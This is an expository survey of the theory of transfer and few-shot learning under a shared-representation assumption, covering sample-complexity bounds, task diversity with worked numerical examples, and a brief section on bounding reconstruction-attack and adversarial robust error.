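# The common-representation assumption in transfer and few-shot learning, and its use in bounding attack error

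## What does it mean for two datasets to share a representation?

Transfer learning means training a model on one dataset and reusing part of it on another. Few-shot learning is the version in which the second dataset is very small, perhaps a handful of labelled examples. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of an app that names the faces in each customer's photographs. Every customer has different friends, and few customers supply enough labelled pictures to train an accurate model from scratch. But faces vary in much the same ways in everyone's album. A common design is therefore to train one neural network on all the albums to extract facial features, then add a small final layer for each customer that maps those features to the names of that customer's friends. A new customer needs only a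 new final layer.

Each customer's naming problem is a task. The albums that train the network are the source, and the new customer's album is the target. The network that turns a picture x into a short list of numbers h(x) is the representation, or feature map, and the small layer on top of it is the head. Practitioners do the same on a larger scale when they take a network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, and retrain only its last layers on new images. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, count this among the most striking successes of transfer learning. Theorists want to know when it is guaranteed to work, and most start by assuming that all the tasks share exactly the same representation. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) calls that assumption "not always realistic" when there are many tasks.

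### The predictive form and the generative form

The assumption comes in two forms, and papers seldom set them side by side. In the predictive form, the label y of an input x in task t is

$$y = f_t(h(x)) + \text{noise},$$

with one h for all tasks and a different head f_t for each. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, use a standard version. Their heads are linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of k features, and the noise is Gaussian and independent of x. The equation has to hold for the target as well as for every source task. The inputs themselves may follow a different distribution in each task.

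The generative form concerns the inputs and leaves labels out. Every data point is

$$x = G(z),$$

where z is a short vector of underlying factors (for a portrait, say, the shape of the face, the pose and the light) and G is a fixed process that turns factors into pixels. All datasets have the same G and differ only in how often each value of z occurs. An album of children and an album of pensioners would be two distributions of z passed through one G.

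The clearest statements of this form come from causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover hidden causes from raw measurements. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) first assume that all "environments" (datasets gathered under different conditions) share one mixing function, which is their term for G. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) likewise attributes every difference between datasets to changes in the mechanisms behind z. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) let G be almost any smooth function that is invertible on its range, the set of points it can output. They also assume that every value of z has positive density in every environment, so each environment can in principle produce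 every point in the range of G. Without this assumption, two datasets could share G and have no image in common.

Both forms require only that a suitable h or G exists, not that anyone can find it. Ng and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen showing that, without further assumptions, many different choices of z and G explain the same data equally well, even when the factors are independent of one another.

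Both forms are also trivially true unless they require that a few features with simple heads are enough, or that z is much shorter than x. Without such limits, any collection of tasks shares the representation h(x) = x, with each head computing its task's full prediction from the raw input, and any collection of datasets shares the generator G(z) = z, with z = x.

### Why neither form implies the other

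Suppose a photograph is reduced to two numbers between 0 and 1, x = (a, b), where a is the width of the face and b is the brightness of the background. Suppose also that the labels depend only on a, with y = 2a plus noise in the source task and y = −3a plus noise in the target task. Then the single feature h(x) = a serves both tasks, and the predictive form holds exactly.

Now suppose every source photograph has a black background, b = 0, while target photographs have backgrounds of every brightness. A generator with one latent number, G(z) = (z, 0), reproduces the source photographs perfectly. Its closest output to the target photograph (0.4, 0.9) is (0.4, 0), which misses by 0.9. This gap is the coverage error, which a later section covers. No other smooth G with one latent number can reproduce all the target photographs, because its range is a curve, which has no area, and the target photographs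 fill a square.

Because h maps (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.9) to the same value, no one can recover the background from h(x) alone, though it isn't needed for prediction. *Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, COLT 1995) gives the extreme case, a representation that outputs "yes" for any image of a handwritten 1 and "no" for everything else. With it, one positive and one negative example are enough to learn to recognise the digit perfectly, but it is useless for any other task. It would also be useless for redrawing the digit.

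Conversely, suppose both datasets share the generator G(z) = z, where z = (a, b) is a pair of numbers, and three tasks have labels a, b and the product ab. The generative form holds, but two features with linear heads cannot serve all three tasks, because the labels are linearly independent and weighted sums of two functions can never yield three linearly independent ones. Adding a third feature solves this, but only until there is a fourth task whose label is linearly independent of the first three.

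This second gap is less fundamental than the first. If G is one-to-one, its inverse is a feature map that recovers z, and a complex enough head can compute any function of x from z. The generative form therefore implies the predictive form when the heads are unrestricted, although such heads may need so much data that sharing the representation no longer helps. The first gap remains even with unrestricted heads, because no head can recover a background that h has discarded.

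### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse with it

Two datasets can share a representation even if their distributions differ. If source and target had the same distribution of inputs and labels, they could be treated as one dataset, and ordinary learning theory would apply. Tripuraneni and colleagues add the assumption that inputs have the same distribution in all tasks, and let only the relation between input and label vary. Du and colleagues let the input distribution vary too, but restrict how it varies.

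Sharing a representation also does not require that one predictor be best for every task. In the photo app, that would mean that all customers had the same friends. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, study this stronger assumption and contrast it with "just a common representation". They use it because a negative result tells us more when it holds even under favorable conditions. They show that even if all tasks have the same best classifier, no algorithm can in general match the best achievable error rate from the samples alone, without being told which sources are informative. This holds however much data each task has, as long as the number of tasks is large enough. They assume no structure on the classifiers, so the result does not contradict the positive theorems that rely on a shared low-dimensional h.

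Similarity between datasets is a third thing again. Theorists measure it in several ways, and the transfer exponent that Hanneke and Xu use is a good specimen. Write $\mathcal{E}_P(g)$ for the excess error of a classifier g on distribution P, that is, how much worse g does than the best classifier available. P has transfer exponent ρ to Q if

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(g) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(g)^{1/\rho}$$

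for every g under consideration and some constant C. A small ρ means that doing well on P nearly guarantees doing well on Q. There is no feature map in this definition, and the two ideas can come apart completely. Take the tasks "is this face wider than average?" and "is this face narrower than average?" on the same photographs. They share the feature a. Yet a perfect classifier for one is wrong on every example of the other, so no finite ρ satisfies the inequality. (*Learning from Similar Linear Representations* covers a middle case, in which each task has its own representation and these are merely close to one another.)

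### From a hope to an assumption

Researchers were already discussing how to learn features across tasks in the 1990s, and *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gave the first general theory. Baxter's learner receives tasks drawn at random from an "environment", which is a probability distribution over tasks. In a face-recognition environment, a typical task is to recognise one particular person, and in a character-recognition environment, it might be to distinguish "A" from all other characters. The learner sees examples from several tasks and picks a feature map f from some class, on top of which each task gets a simple output function g. A good f is one that performs well on average on new tasks from the same environment when combined with the best g for each task. Baxter regarded learning a fixed list of tasks as ordinary learning with a richer set of candidate functions.

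Baxter also describes an early experiment with Bartlett that illustrates the theory's aim. They trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then kept it fixed while learning 2,600 new ones.

In this framework, the source and target are connected because both come from the same environment. Baxter's main theorems do not require that a good common feature map exist. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, keep the environment and write each predictor as f∘h, with the same h for all tasks. They call the existence of a good h a "hope" or a "belief" rather than an assumption, because their proofs do not use it. Their bounds compare the learned predictor with the best that any h and f in the chosen classes could achieve. If no good shared h exists, the bounds still hold, but they only guarantee performance close to that of a useless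 predictor.

The later papers turned this hope into an assumption. Du et al. and Tripuraneni et al. assume that a true representation generates the labels of every task, including the target. Instead of drawing tasks at random, they impose conditions on how the source tasks relate to the target. This lets them use the source data much more efficiently (the next section gives the rates), but their guarantees for the target depend on the shared representation existing. The guarantees of Maurer et al. would still hold without it. Anyone who applies the newer theorems in another field also depends on this assumption.

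### Attack error and robust error

Researchers in security and privacy theory have borrowed the assumption to bound two quantities that have little in common. One of them, attack error, belongs to privacy. A reconstruction attack tries to recover private data from something computed from that data, such as a trained model, and the attack error is the distance between what it recovers and the truth. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) measures it as the expected squared distance between the recovered record and the real one, divided by the number of dimensions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks on image models, average the distance from each recovered image to the nearest true one. They also report the share of the true dataset that the recovered images match, because an attack that returned only copies of one training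 image would have a tiny average distance while exposing only one record.

A small attack error means a large leak, but a leak can also be large when the error is large. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) describes an attacker who targets a classifier of cats and dogs and obtains images of cats and dogs, none of them from the training set. The error on each image may be large, but the attacker has still learned what sort of data to expect.

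A proof that attack error is small has to assume something about data the attacker has never seen. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) shows why for one family of attacks, which look for a dataset consistent with certain equations that a trained network's weights satisfy. Infinitely many datasets besides the true training set are consistent with these equations, and for two-layer networks whose training data do not span the whole input space, some of them are arbitrarily far from the true one. In experiments on synthetic data and on CIFAR, a standard set of small images, the reconstructions were further from the real data when the attacker's prior knowledge was weaker.

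Such knowledge often comes from the attacker's auxiliary data. Wen and colleagues distinguish attackers with data from the same distribution as the private data (pictures of the same person) from those with data from a similar one (human faces in general). In either case, guaranteeing that the attack succeeds requires a link between the auxiliary data and the private data. The generative form might provide one. If both datasets consist of points G(z) with the same G, a generator trained on the auxiliary data might also be able to output the private data. The predictive form alone is too weak for this, because h may have dropped the background. A proof that attack error is *large*, by contrast, must hold whatever the attacker knows. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* gives such a proof without assuming a shared representation. It uses differential privacy, which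 limits how much any single record can influence the trained model.

Robust error is about wrong predictions and involves no private data. Someone alters an input slightly to make the model fail, within a set limit; *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) allows any altered input x′ within a ball of radius r around x. With a loss function ℓ that scores each prediction, the robust error is the average of the worst loss in that ball:

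$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|<r} \ell\big(f(h(x')),\,y\big)\Big].$$

*Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) aims for low attack error on a target task that wasn't used to train the representation. It assumes that the labels in each task can be predicted by applying a task-specific linear function to a shared representation.

Here the unseen data include the altered inputs, which need not resemble anything in the source or the target. In the source photographs with the black backdrop, b is always 0, so the features h(x) = a and h′(x) = a + 10b have the same ordinary error and cannot be told apart by testing on unaltered photographs. But brightening the background by 0.1 changes h′ by 1.0 and does not change h.

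## How much data does a shared representation save?

Fitting a linear rule to inputs with d coordinates takes more than d examples. If the labels depend on only k known combinations of those coordinates, a small multiple of k examples is enough. Few-shot learning uses other tasks to find those combinations, and Du and colleagues worked out how much data this takes.

In their basic setting there are T source tasks with n₁ labelled examples each, and a target task with n₂. The shared representation is linear, like the heads: h(x) = Bᵀx, where B is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Their theorem bounds the excess risk on the target, which is half the mean squared gap between the learned predictions and the best possible ones. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

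$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_2}\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Ordinary linear regression on the target data alone gives σ²d/n₂.

### The two-stage algorithm

The first stage looks for one matrix B and T heads w₁, …, w_T that together minimise the squared error on all the source examples:

$$\min_{B,\,w_1,\dots,w_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\big(y_{t,i}-w_t^\top B^\top x_{t,i}\big)^2 .$$

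The second stage keeps the learned matrix B̂, discards the source heads, and fits a new head to the n₂ target examples by least squares. This is ordinary regression with k inputs instead of d.

The first stage could be hard to compute, because B is multiplied by the heads, which makes the problem non-convex. Du and colleagues assume that the learner finds the global minimum. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) makes this assumption more plausible. It shows that with enough source data, every local minimum of a slightly modified objective (within a bounded region) gives features close to the true ones. Gradient descent therefore has a good chance of finding them.

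Each term in the bound is roughly a number of unknowns divided by the number of examples that help determine them. The matrix B has dk entries, which all n₁T source examples help determine. The new head has k entries, which only the n₂ target examples help determine.

### A worked example

With d = 1000, k = 10, T = 50, n₁ = 4000 and n₂ = 100, the source term kd/(n₁T) is 10,000/200,000 = 0.05 and the target term k/n₂ is 10/100 = 0.10. The bound is therefore 0.15 in units of the noise variance, ignoring constants. Without transfer, the corresponding value is d/n₂ = 10.

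The 10 is not a realistic forecast, because the formula d/n₂ only makes sense once n₂ exceeds d. With 100 examples and 1000 unknowns, infinitely many linear rules fit the data perfectly. It is fairer to compare how many target examples a learner needs to reach 0.15, which is about 6,700 without source data and 100 with it.

The full theorem includes a logarithmic factor that reduces the saving but doesn't eliminate it. The source term is multiplied by log(κn₁), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs over all directions and tasks. Even in the best case, κ = 1, this factor is about 8.3, which raises the source term to 0.41 and the total to 0.51. A learner without source data could match that total with about 1,900 target examples.

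The two terms (again without the logarithm) are equal when n₁T = dn₂, whatever the value of k, which is 100,000 source examples here. Beyond that point, more source data helps less and less, because no amount of it reduces the target term of 0.10. Doubling the number of source tasks to 100 lowers the bound from 0.15 to 0.125, while doubling the target examples to 200 instead lowers it to 0.10.

Some of the theorem's conditions are demanding. T must be at least 2k, n₂ must be a large enough multiple of k, and n₁ must be a large enough multiple of d. The theorem doesn't specify the multiples, so 4,000 against 1,000 might not qualify. The condition on n₁ means that every source task has enough data for a learner to solve it without the others, so the shared representation saves data only on the target task. Du and colleagues also assume task diversity and covariance dominance, meaning roughly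 that the source tasks use every feature and the source inputs vary wherever the target inputs do. A later section discusses both assumptions.

Finally, the bound is an average over target heads drawn at random, with no direction strongly favoured. For a single fixed target head, the guarantee is weaker:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk^2}{n_1T}+\frac{k^2}{n_1}+\frac{k}{n_2}\right).$$

In the example this is 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.10, or about 0.63, ignoring logarithmic factors. This version is the right one for someone who cares about one particular target, such as an attacker or a single customer.

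### How the proof works

The learned matrix and heads minimise the squared error on the source labels, so they fit those labels at least as well as the true ones do. Let Δ_t be the difference between the learned and true coefficients in task t, X_t the matrix of its inputs and z_t the noise in its labels. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_t \|X_t\Delta_t\|^2\ \le\ 2\sum_t \langle z_t,\,X_t\Delta_t\rangle .$$

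The left side is the error on the source inputs. It can be large only if the noise happens to line up with it.

All the Δ_t lie in one subspace with at most 2k dimensions, k for the learned features and k for the true ones, which limits how much the noise can line up with them. If this subspace were fixed in advance, the noise would have about 2k components in it per task, contributing an error of order σ²kT in total. But the algorithm chooses B̂ after seeing the noisy labels, and may choose a subspace that fits the noise unusually well. To allow for this, Du and colleagues cover the set of all such subspaces with a fine grid and make the argument hold at every grid point at once. The number of grid points is exponential in dk, and its logarithm enters the bound, so searching for the features adds σ²dk log(κn₁).

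The next step carries this result to the target. A small source error means that the learned features can reproduce almost everything that the source heads take from the true features. Task diversity ensures that no true feature escapes this test, and covariance dominance ensures that the result carries over to the target inputs. In symbols, diversity says that the heads have total squared weight of at least order T/k in every direction. Dividing the source error by n₁T/k therefore bounds the error summed over all k features. A random target head puts weight of about 1/k on each feature, which cancels the factor k and leaves

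$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk\log(\kappa n_1)}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_1}\right).$$

The second piece is at most k/n₂ if n₁ is at least n₂, so it can be absorbed into the target term. A fixed target head might depend entirely on the worst-learned feature. The averaging then fails, which is why the weaker bound has an extra factor of k.

Fitting the new head adds σ²k/n₂ to the error, because the noise in the target labels has k components along the learned features. The proof must also show that a good fit on the n₂ target examples means a good fit on new ones. For this, n₂ only needs to be much larger than k, not d. The target examples weren't used to choose B̂, so the subspace that contains the learned and true features doesn't depend on them.

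### Why earlier bounds needed many tasks

Maurer et al. had already bounded the error on a new task, but their bound has the form 1/√T + 1/√n₂, which does not depend on the number of examples per source task. A thousand times as many photographs from each of the same 50 customers would therefore not improve the guarantee.

In the linear setting, Tripuraneni and colleagues calculate that this older bound becomes k√d/√T + √(k/n₂). In the worked example, the first term is about 45, and reducing it to 0.15 would take about 4.4 million source tasks. The comparison is rough because both calculations drop constants, but the gap is too large for constants to explain.

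The dependence on T is inherent in the setting, because Maurer et al. draw their tasks at random from an environment and the sample can miss a kind of task. Suppose one task in 50 depends on the background of a photograph and the rest depend on the face. A sample of 50 tasks then contains no background task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. When that happens, no number of photographs per task will teach the learner that the background matters, and it will fail on one new task in 50. In such examples the expected error falls no faster than 1/T. Du and colleagues cite Maurer et al. for lower bounds of this kind, of order 1/T when some predictor in the class is perfect and 1/√T in general.

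Du and colleagues get past the barrier by assuming that the T source tasks cover every feature the target task could use. Under this assumption, extra examples from any source task help the learner estimate those features. Earlier work analysed the same natural algorithm, so the faster rate comes from the coverage assumption and is only as credible as that assumption. A learner cannot check the assumption from source data alone.

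Du and colleagues note that their results also apply to a single source dataset with many classes, such as ImageNet, if the classes are diverse enough. The source term becomes dk/n₁, where n₁ is now the size of the whole dataset, and the number of classes no longer appears in it.

### Beyond linear features

*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives two general benchmarks for how much data a shared representation can save. In these benchmarks, H is the set of candidate representations, F is the set of candidate heads, and C(·) is the complexity of a set. A learner that treats T tasks separately needs data in proportion to T(C(H) + C(F)), because it searches for a representation again in every task. A learner that already knew the representation would need data in proportion to only TC(F).

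Tripuraneni and colleagues, in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove that a two-stage learner pays for the representation once. Its source data must grow in proportion to C(H) + TC(F), and a new task then costs only C(F). The excess risk on the new task is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H)+T\,C(F)}{n_1T}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{n_2}},$$

where ν measures task diversity and logarithms are again left out. The theorem covers nonlinear features and heads and many loss functions, though only for tasks with the same input distribution.

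The complexity C measures how easily a set of functions can fit pure noise. To test this, we assign a random number to each of N inputs and find the function in the set whose outputs match those numbers best. A richer set will contain a better match. The average quality of the best match is called the Gaussian complexity. For most sets with finitely many parameters, it shrinks like √(C/N) as N grows, where C is a constant that depends on the set. C may be close to the number of parameters, or it may depend on how large the weights can be. For linear heads on k features, it is about k.

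The proof compares the learned representation with the true one in two ways. The first measures how much worse the learned features are on average over the source tasks, when each task uses its best head. The second measures the same gap for the least favourable new task. The diversity parameter ν is the conversion factor between the two. A "chain rule" splits the complexity of the combined predictors into a part for H and a part for F, so a reader can directly insert a bound for a particular kind of network.

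This generality comes at a price, and the worked example shows how high it can be. For logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from linear features, the theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{dk^2}{n_1T}}+\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_1}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_2}},$$

compared with √(d/n₂) for learning the target alone. If the heads have length 1, ν can be at most 1/k. With the same sample sizes as before, the transfer bound is then about 7.9 and the bound for learning alone about 3.2. A predictor that always answers "fifty-fifty" has a loss of only 0.69, so neither number is informative. It would take about 100 million source examples, instead of 200,000, to bring the source part down to the size of the target part, which is 0.32. The theorem establishes that transfer wins eventually. For realistic sample sizes it may guarantee nothing, even where transfer works well.

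The result is more encouraging for deep networks. A deep network's complexity includes the product of the weight limits of all its layers, which can be very large. In the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, this product appears only in the source term, where it is divided by n₁T. The target term depends only on the last layer, which fits the common practice of retraining only that layer.

Du and colleagues also go beyond linear features, while keeping linear heads and squared error. For a general set of representations, they replace dk with a measure of how well differences between candidate predictors can line up with noise, and they keep the faster rate without the square root. They also show that a penalty on the size of the weights can replace the limit on the number of features, because it makes the target head rely mostly on features that were useful in the source tasks. They prove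 a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, though the rate has the square root again.

### How close the linear bounds are to optimal

Could a cleverer algorithm find linear features from much less data? Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan gave what they believe to be the first lower bound for this problem. They measure the error by the sine of the largest angle between the true feature subspace and the estimated one. It is 0 if the two coincide and 1 if the estimate misses some true direction entirely. They show that for any algorithm there are features for which, with probability at least 1/4, this error is at least of order

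$$\sqrt{\frac{dk}{n_1T}}.$$

Parameter counting suggests the same answer, since specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers, or 9,900 in the worked example. The proof of the lower bound constructs a large family of subspaces that are far apart but produce data that are hard to distinguish. The square of the lower bound is dk/(n₁T), the same as the source term of Du and colleagues. The bound applies to recovering the features, not directly to predicting target labels.

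The same paper gives an algorithm that comes fairly close. It computes the average of y²xxᵀ over all source examples and keeps the k directions in which this matrix is largest. These tend to be the relevant directions, because labels far from zero tend to come with inputs that are large along them. The algorithm fits no heads, and it works even with a constant number of examples per source task, too few to learn any single task alone, provided that there are roughly dk tasks or more. It therefore avoids the strictest condition in the theorem of Du and colleagues, that n₁ exceed d, but it assumes that the inputs are Gaussian.

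The resulting bound on the target error is of order dk²/(n₁T) + k/n₂ in units of the noise variance. In the worked example this is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, close to the 0.63 that Du and colleagues give for a fixed target head. The source term, dk²/(n₁T), is k times the corresponding term in the lower bound.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also use their analysis to identify when transfer may hurt. If δ is the error in the estimated subspace, the target error is at most of order δ² + k/n₂. The δ² term is a bias that target data cannot remove, because the second stage never changes the features. If δ² is much larger than d/n₂, this bound is worse than the bound for learning from the target data alone. For well-spread tasks, avoiding this requires the ratio of source to target examples to be well above k². Here the ratio is 2,000 and k² is 100, so transfer should help. If the target had 10,000 examples,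 the ratio would be only 20, and learning from the target data alone could be the better choice.

Theorists have since closed most of the gap between upper and lower bounds. The key quantity is λ, the average squared size of the task coefficients along the shared direction that the tasks use least. *Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) reports that no earlier work had found the optimal rate even when the tasks represent all directions well. Its lower bound for linear regression went unmatched in general until Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, proved that an algorithm attains it. The optimal error in the subspace is of order

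$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda n_1T}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda^2n_1^2T}},$$

or 1 if this expression is larger than 1.

If the heads have length 1 and are spread evenly over the k features, then λ = 1/k and the squared error is about dk/(n₁T), or 0.05 in the worked example. Cai and colleagues show that the excess risk on a target task is at most of order k/n₂ plus this squared error, which again gives 0.15. This bound holds for a single target task without averaging over random heads, so the extra factor of k was a limitation of the earlier analysis.

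Their algorithm fits each source task separately by least squares, rescales the fitted coefficients so that the noise is equally large in every direction, and then looks for the subspace that the coefficients share. Without the rescaling, this can fail, because the errors in the fits are larger in directions in which the inputs vary less, and this uneven noise can look like a shared feature. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the problem persists no matter how many tasks there are.

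For uneven tasks, Cai and colleagues consider T − 1 tasks that all depend on one direction and a single task that depends on another, so that λ = 1/T. With d = 1000, n₁ = 4000 and T = 50, the older upper bound is about 3.5, which is vacuous because the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1. The new bound is about 0.56. The square of its main term is d/n₁ = 0.25, which is what the rare task could achieve by itself with its 4,000 examples. The other 196,000 examples contribute almost nothing to learning the rare direction. Pooling all the source examples therefore helps only with features that many tasks use.

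The second term in the rate matters when n₁, the number of examples per task, falls below about 1/λ. The noise in each task's estimate then exceeds the signal in the weakest direction, and halving n₁ requires four times as many tasks instead of twice as many. Cai and colleagues also prove the first lower bounds for yes-or-no classification with Gaussian inputs and for a class of nonlinear regression problems, showing that the same two-term rate is optimal for the former and optimal up to logarithmic factors for the latter.

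### Tasks with only a handful of examples

The results so far rely on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Aliakbarpour and colleagues ask what is possible without any such assumption. In their main case, the representation is linear with k features, the labels are yes or no, and each head is a halfspace, which outputs yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other.

They first consider a fixed list of T tasks, all of which the learner has to solve. The right measure for this case is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the predictors can label in every possible way. They show that it is exactly T(d + 1) when T is at most k, and of order dk + kT when T is larger. Sharing a representation therefore saves nothing in the worst case until there are more than k tasks, because with k or fewer, each task can have its own feature. For 50 tasks with d = 1000 and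 k = 10, the VC dimension is of order 10,500 with a shared representation, compared with 50,050 for separate learning.

In metalearning, the learner only has to output a good representation for future tasks and doesn't need to solve any of the training tasks. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that k + 2 examples per task are enough for this if some shared representation with k features allows perfect classification, and that k + 1 are not. A halfspace over k features can fit any labels on k + 1 points in general position, so a dataset of that size fits every candidate representation and can't help the learner choose between them. With k + 2 points, there may be no perfect fit, so the algorithm picks the representation under which the fewest training tasks have data that no halfspace can fit.

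This signal is very weak. Suppose a representation is bad, in the sense that even the best head has error ε on a task. A large sample from the task will then almost certainly be impossible to fit, and it must contain some k + 2 points that are already impossible to fit by themselves. But a random choice of k + 2 points may hit such a group only rarely. The number of tasks in the theorem is therefore

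$$dk^2\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2},$$

linear in d and exponential in k. For d = 1000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²¹ tasks, ignoring constants. With one feature and heads that simply apply a threshold in a known direction, a separate theorem asks for only two examples per task and about 230,000 tasks. The contrast with the method of Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan is striking. Theirs also works with a constant number of examples per task but needs only about dk = 10,000 tasks, because it can exploit Gaussian inputs (and it deals with regression, so the comparison is loose).

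Even with a perfect representation, the learner needs about k/ε² examples from the new task to fit a head to error ε, or 1,000 in this case. If each training task also has about that many examples, the exponential disappears, and about dk²/ε⁴ tasks are enough.

We only partly know whether transformers, the networks behind language models, come near these limits. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) studies a simplified transformer trained on many classification tasks whose data come from Gaussian mixtures. Its bounds do not depend on d, which doesn't contradict the lower bounds for linear regression because those concern a different problem. We don't yet know the minimum number of tasks needed in this classification setting, or how many tasks an extra example per task can replace.

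### Does more source data make the target easier to learn?

In the bound of Du and colleagues, more source data shrinks the first term but does not change k/n₂. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, argue that in practice, models trained on more source data also improve faster as they see more target data. They call this the data scaling law and say that earlier theory, including that of Du and colleagues, cannot explain it.

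The criticism is fair as far as the target term goes, but the term follows from the model. If exactly k features with linear heads describe every task, then perfect knowledge of the features still leaves k numbers to estimate, and no amount of source data can change that. Fukuchi and colleagues drop the fixed k. They allow heads of any complexity J, where J might be the number of nonzero weights. A more complex head can approximate the truth better, with an error of order J^(−2α), but costs more to learn, with an error of order J ln(n₂)/n₂. The best compromise gives a target error of order

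$$\left(\frac{n_2}{\ln n_2}\right)^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}.$$

Better features simplify the remaining problem, which raises α. With n₂ = 1000, raising α from 1 to 2 would reduce this error from about 0.036 to 0.019.

Their algorithm therefore judges a representation by how complex a head each source task needs on top of it, and picks the one for which the most demanding task needs the simplest head. It has to estimate that complexity from the source data, and more data makes the estimate more accurate. Fukuchi and colleagues prove that the resulting target error is of order

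$$\left(\frac{n_2}{\ln n_2}\right)^{-\beta^*+O(1/\ln^{\gamma} n_1)},$$

where β* is the exponent for the best available representation and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Source data now improves the exponent itself. But the improvement is very slow. Even with γ = 1, halving the guaranteed shortfall in the exponent requires squaring the number of examples per source task, for instance from a thousand to a million.

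Four standard meta-learning algorithms were trained on Mini-ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Adding a penalty on the size of the network's weights clearly reduced the error for a given amount of fine-tuning data. This supports the idea that simpler models transfer better, but it doesn't test the rate the theorem predicts, because the penalty is a stand-in for the theorem's complexity estimate. The theorem covers only regression, and no one has yet found a concrete set of feature maps that satisfies its assumptions.

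## Which other conditions does transfer need?

Suppose every source task predicts its label from the width of the face, a, and the target task predicts its label from the brightness of the background, b. The representation h(x) = (a, b) works for every task with a linear head, so the common-representation assumption holds exactly, but transfer still fails.

Suppose each picture consists of d = 1000 independent coordinates with variance 1, two of which are a and b, and a learner looks for k = 2 features in the source data. It finds a easily, because a predicts the source labels. The other 999 coordinates, and all mixtures of them, are equally useless for predicting source labels, so the second feature is whichever direction happens to line up with the noise. On average, such a direction captures 1/999 of the variance of b, which leaves about 99.9% of the variation in the target unexplained,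 whatever head the learner then fits. More source data of this kind improves the estimate of a but leaves the second feature arbitrary. Only target data can help, and learning b from scratch takes on the order of d target examples.

Tripuraneni and colleagues give the general reason, which is that the learner observes h only through the labels that the source heads produce from it. If no source head uses a particular component of h, the learner cannot distinguish that component from a spurious one using the source data.

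### Task diversity

Task diversity rules this case out. Du and colleagues define it for linear heads. Put the source heads side by side in a matrix W = [w₁, …, w_T] with k rows and T columns. Its squared singular values σ₁² ≥ … ≥ σ_k² are the total squared weights that the heads put on k perpendicular directions, from the most used to the least used. Each head has length about 1, so these values add up to about T and average about T/k. The condition is that the smallest is not far below the average:

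$$\sigma_k^2(W)\ \ge\ \text{const}\cdot\frac{T}{k}.$$

With 50 tasks and two features, a and b, if 25 heads use only a and 25 use only b, then σ₂² = 25, which equals T/k. If 49 heads use only a and one uses only b, σ₂² = 1. If all 50 use only a, σ₂² = 0, which is the counterexample above. If enough heads are drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't strongly favour any direction, they satisfy the condition with high probability.

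Singular values make no sense for nonlinear heads, so Tripuraneni and colleagues compare losses instead. Let R_t be the expected loss on task t, and let h′ be any candidate representation. Its average shortfall on the source tasks is

$$\bar d(h')=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{f'}\big[R_t(f'\circ h')-R_t(f_t\circ h)\big],$$

where each task may choose its best head f′ for h′. Its worst shortfall on a new task is

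$$d(h')=\max_{f_0}\min_{f'}\big[R_0(f'\circ h')-R_0(f_0\circ h)\big],$$

where f₀ ranges over the heads that the target might have, and the target labels come from f₀∘h. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every candidate h′ satisfies

$$d(h')\ \le\ \frac{\bar d(h')}{\nu}+\varepsilon.$$

In the counterexample, a representation that keeps a and drops b has zero source shortfall but a large target shortfall, so no positive ν satisfies the definition unless ε is large. For linear heads and squared loss, the definition reduces to the one with singular values, with ε equal to zero and ν of order σ_k²/T.

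A small ν loosens the error bound, because the general theorem multiplies the source part of the bound by 1/ν. With the 25–25 split ν is about 1/2, and with the 49–1 split it is about 1/50, which makes the source part 25 times as large. That part shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples per task, so offsetting the increase takes 625 times as many examples from every task.

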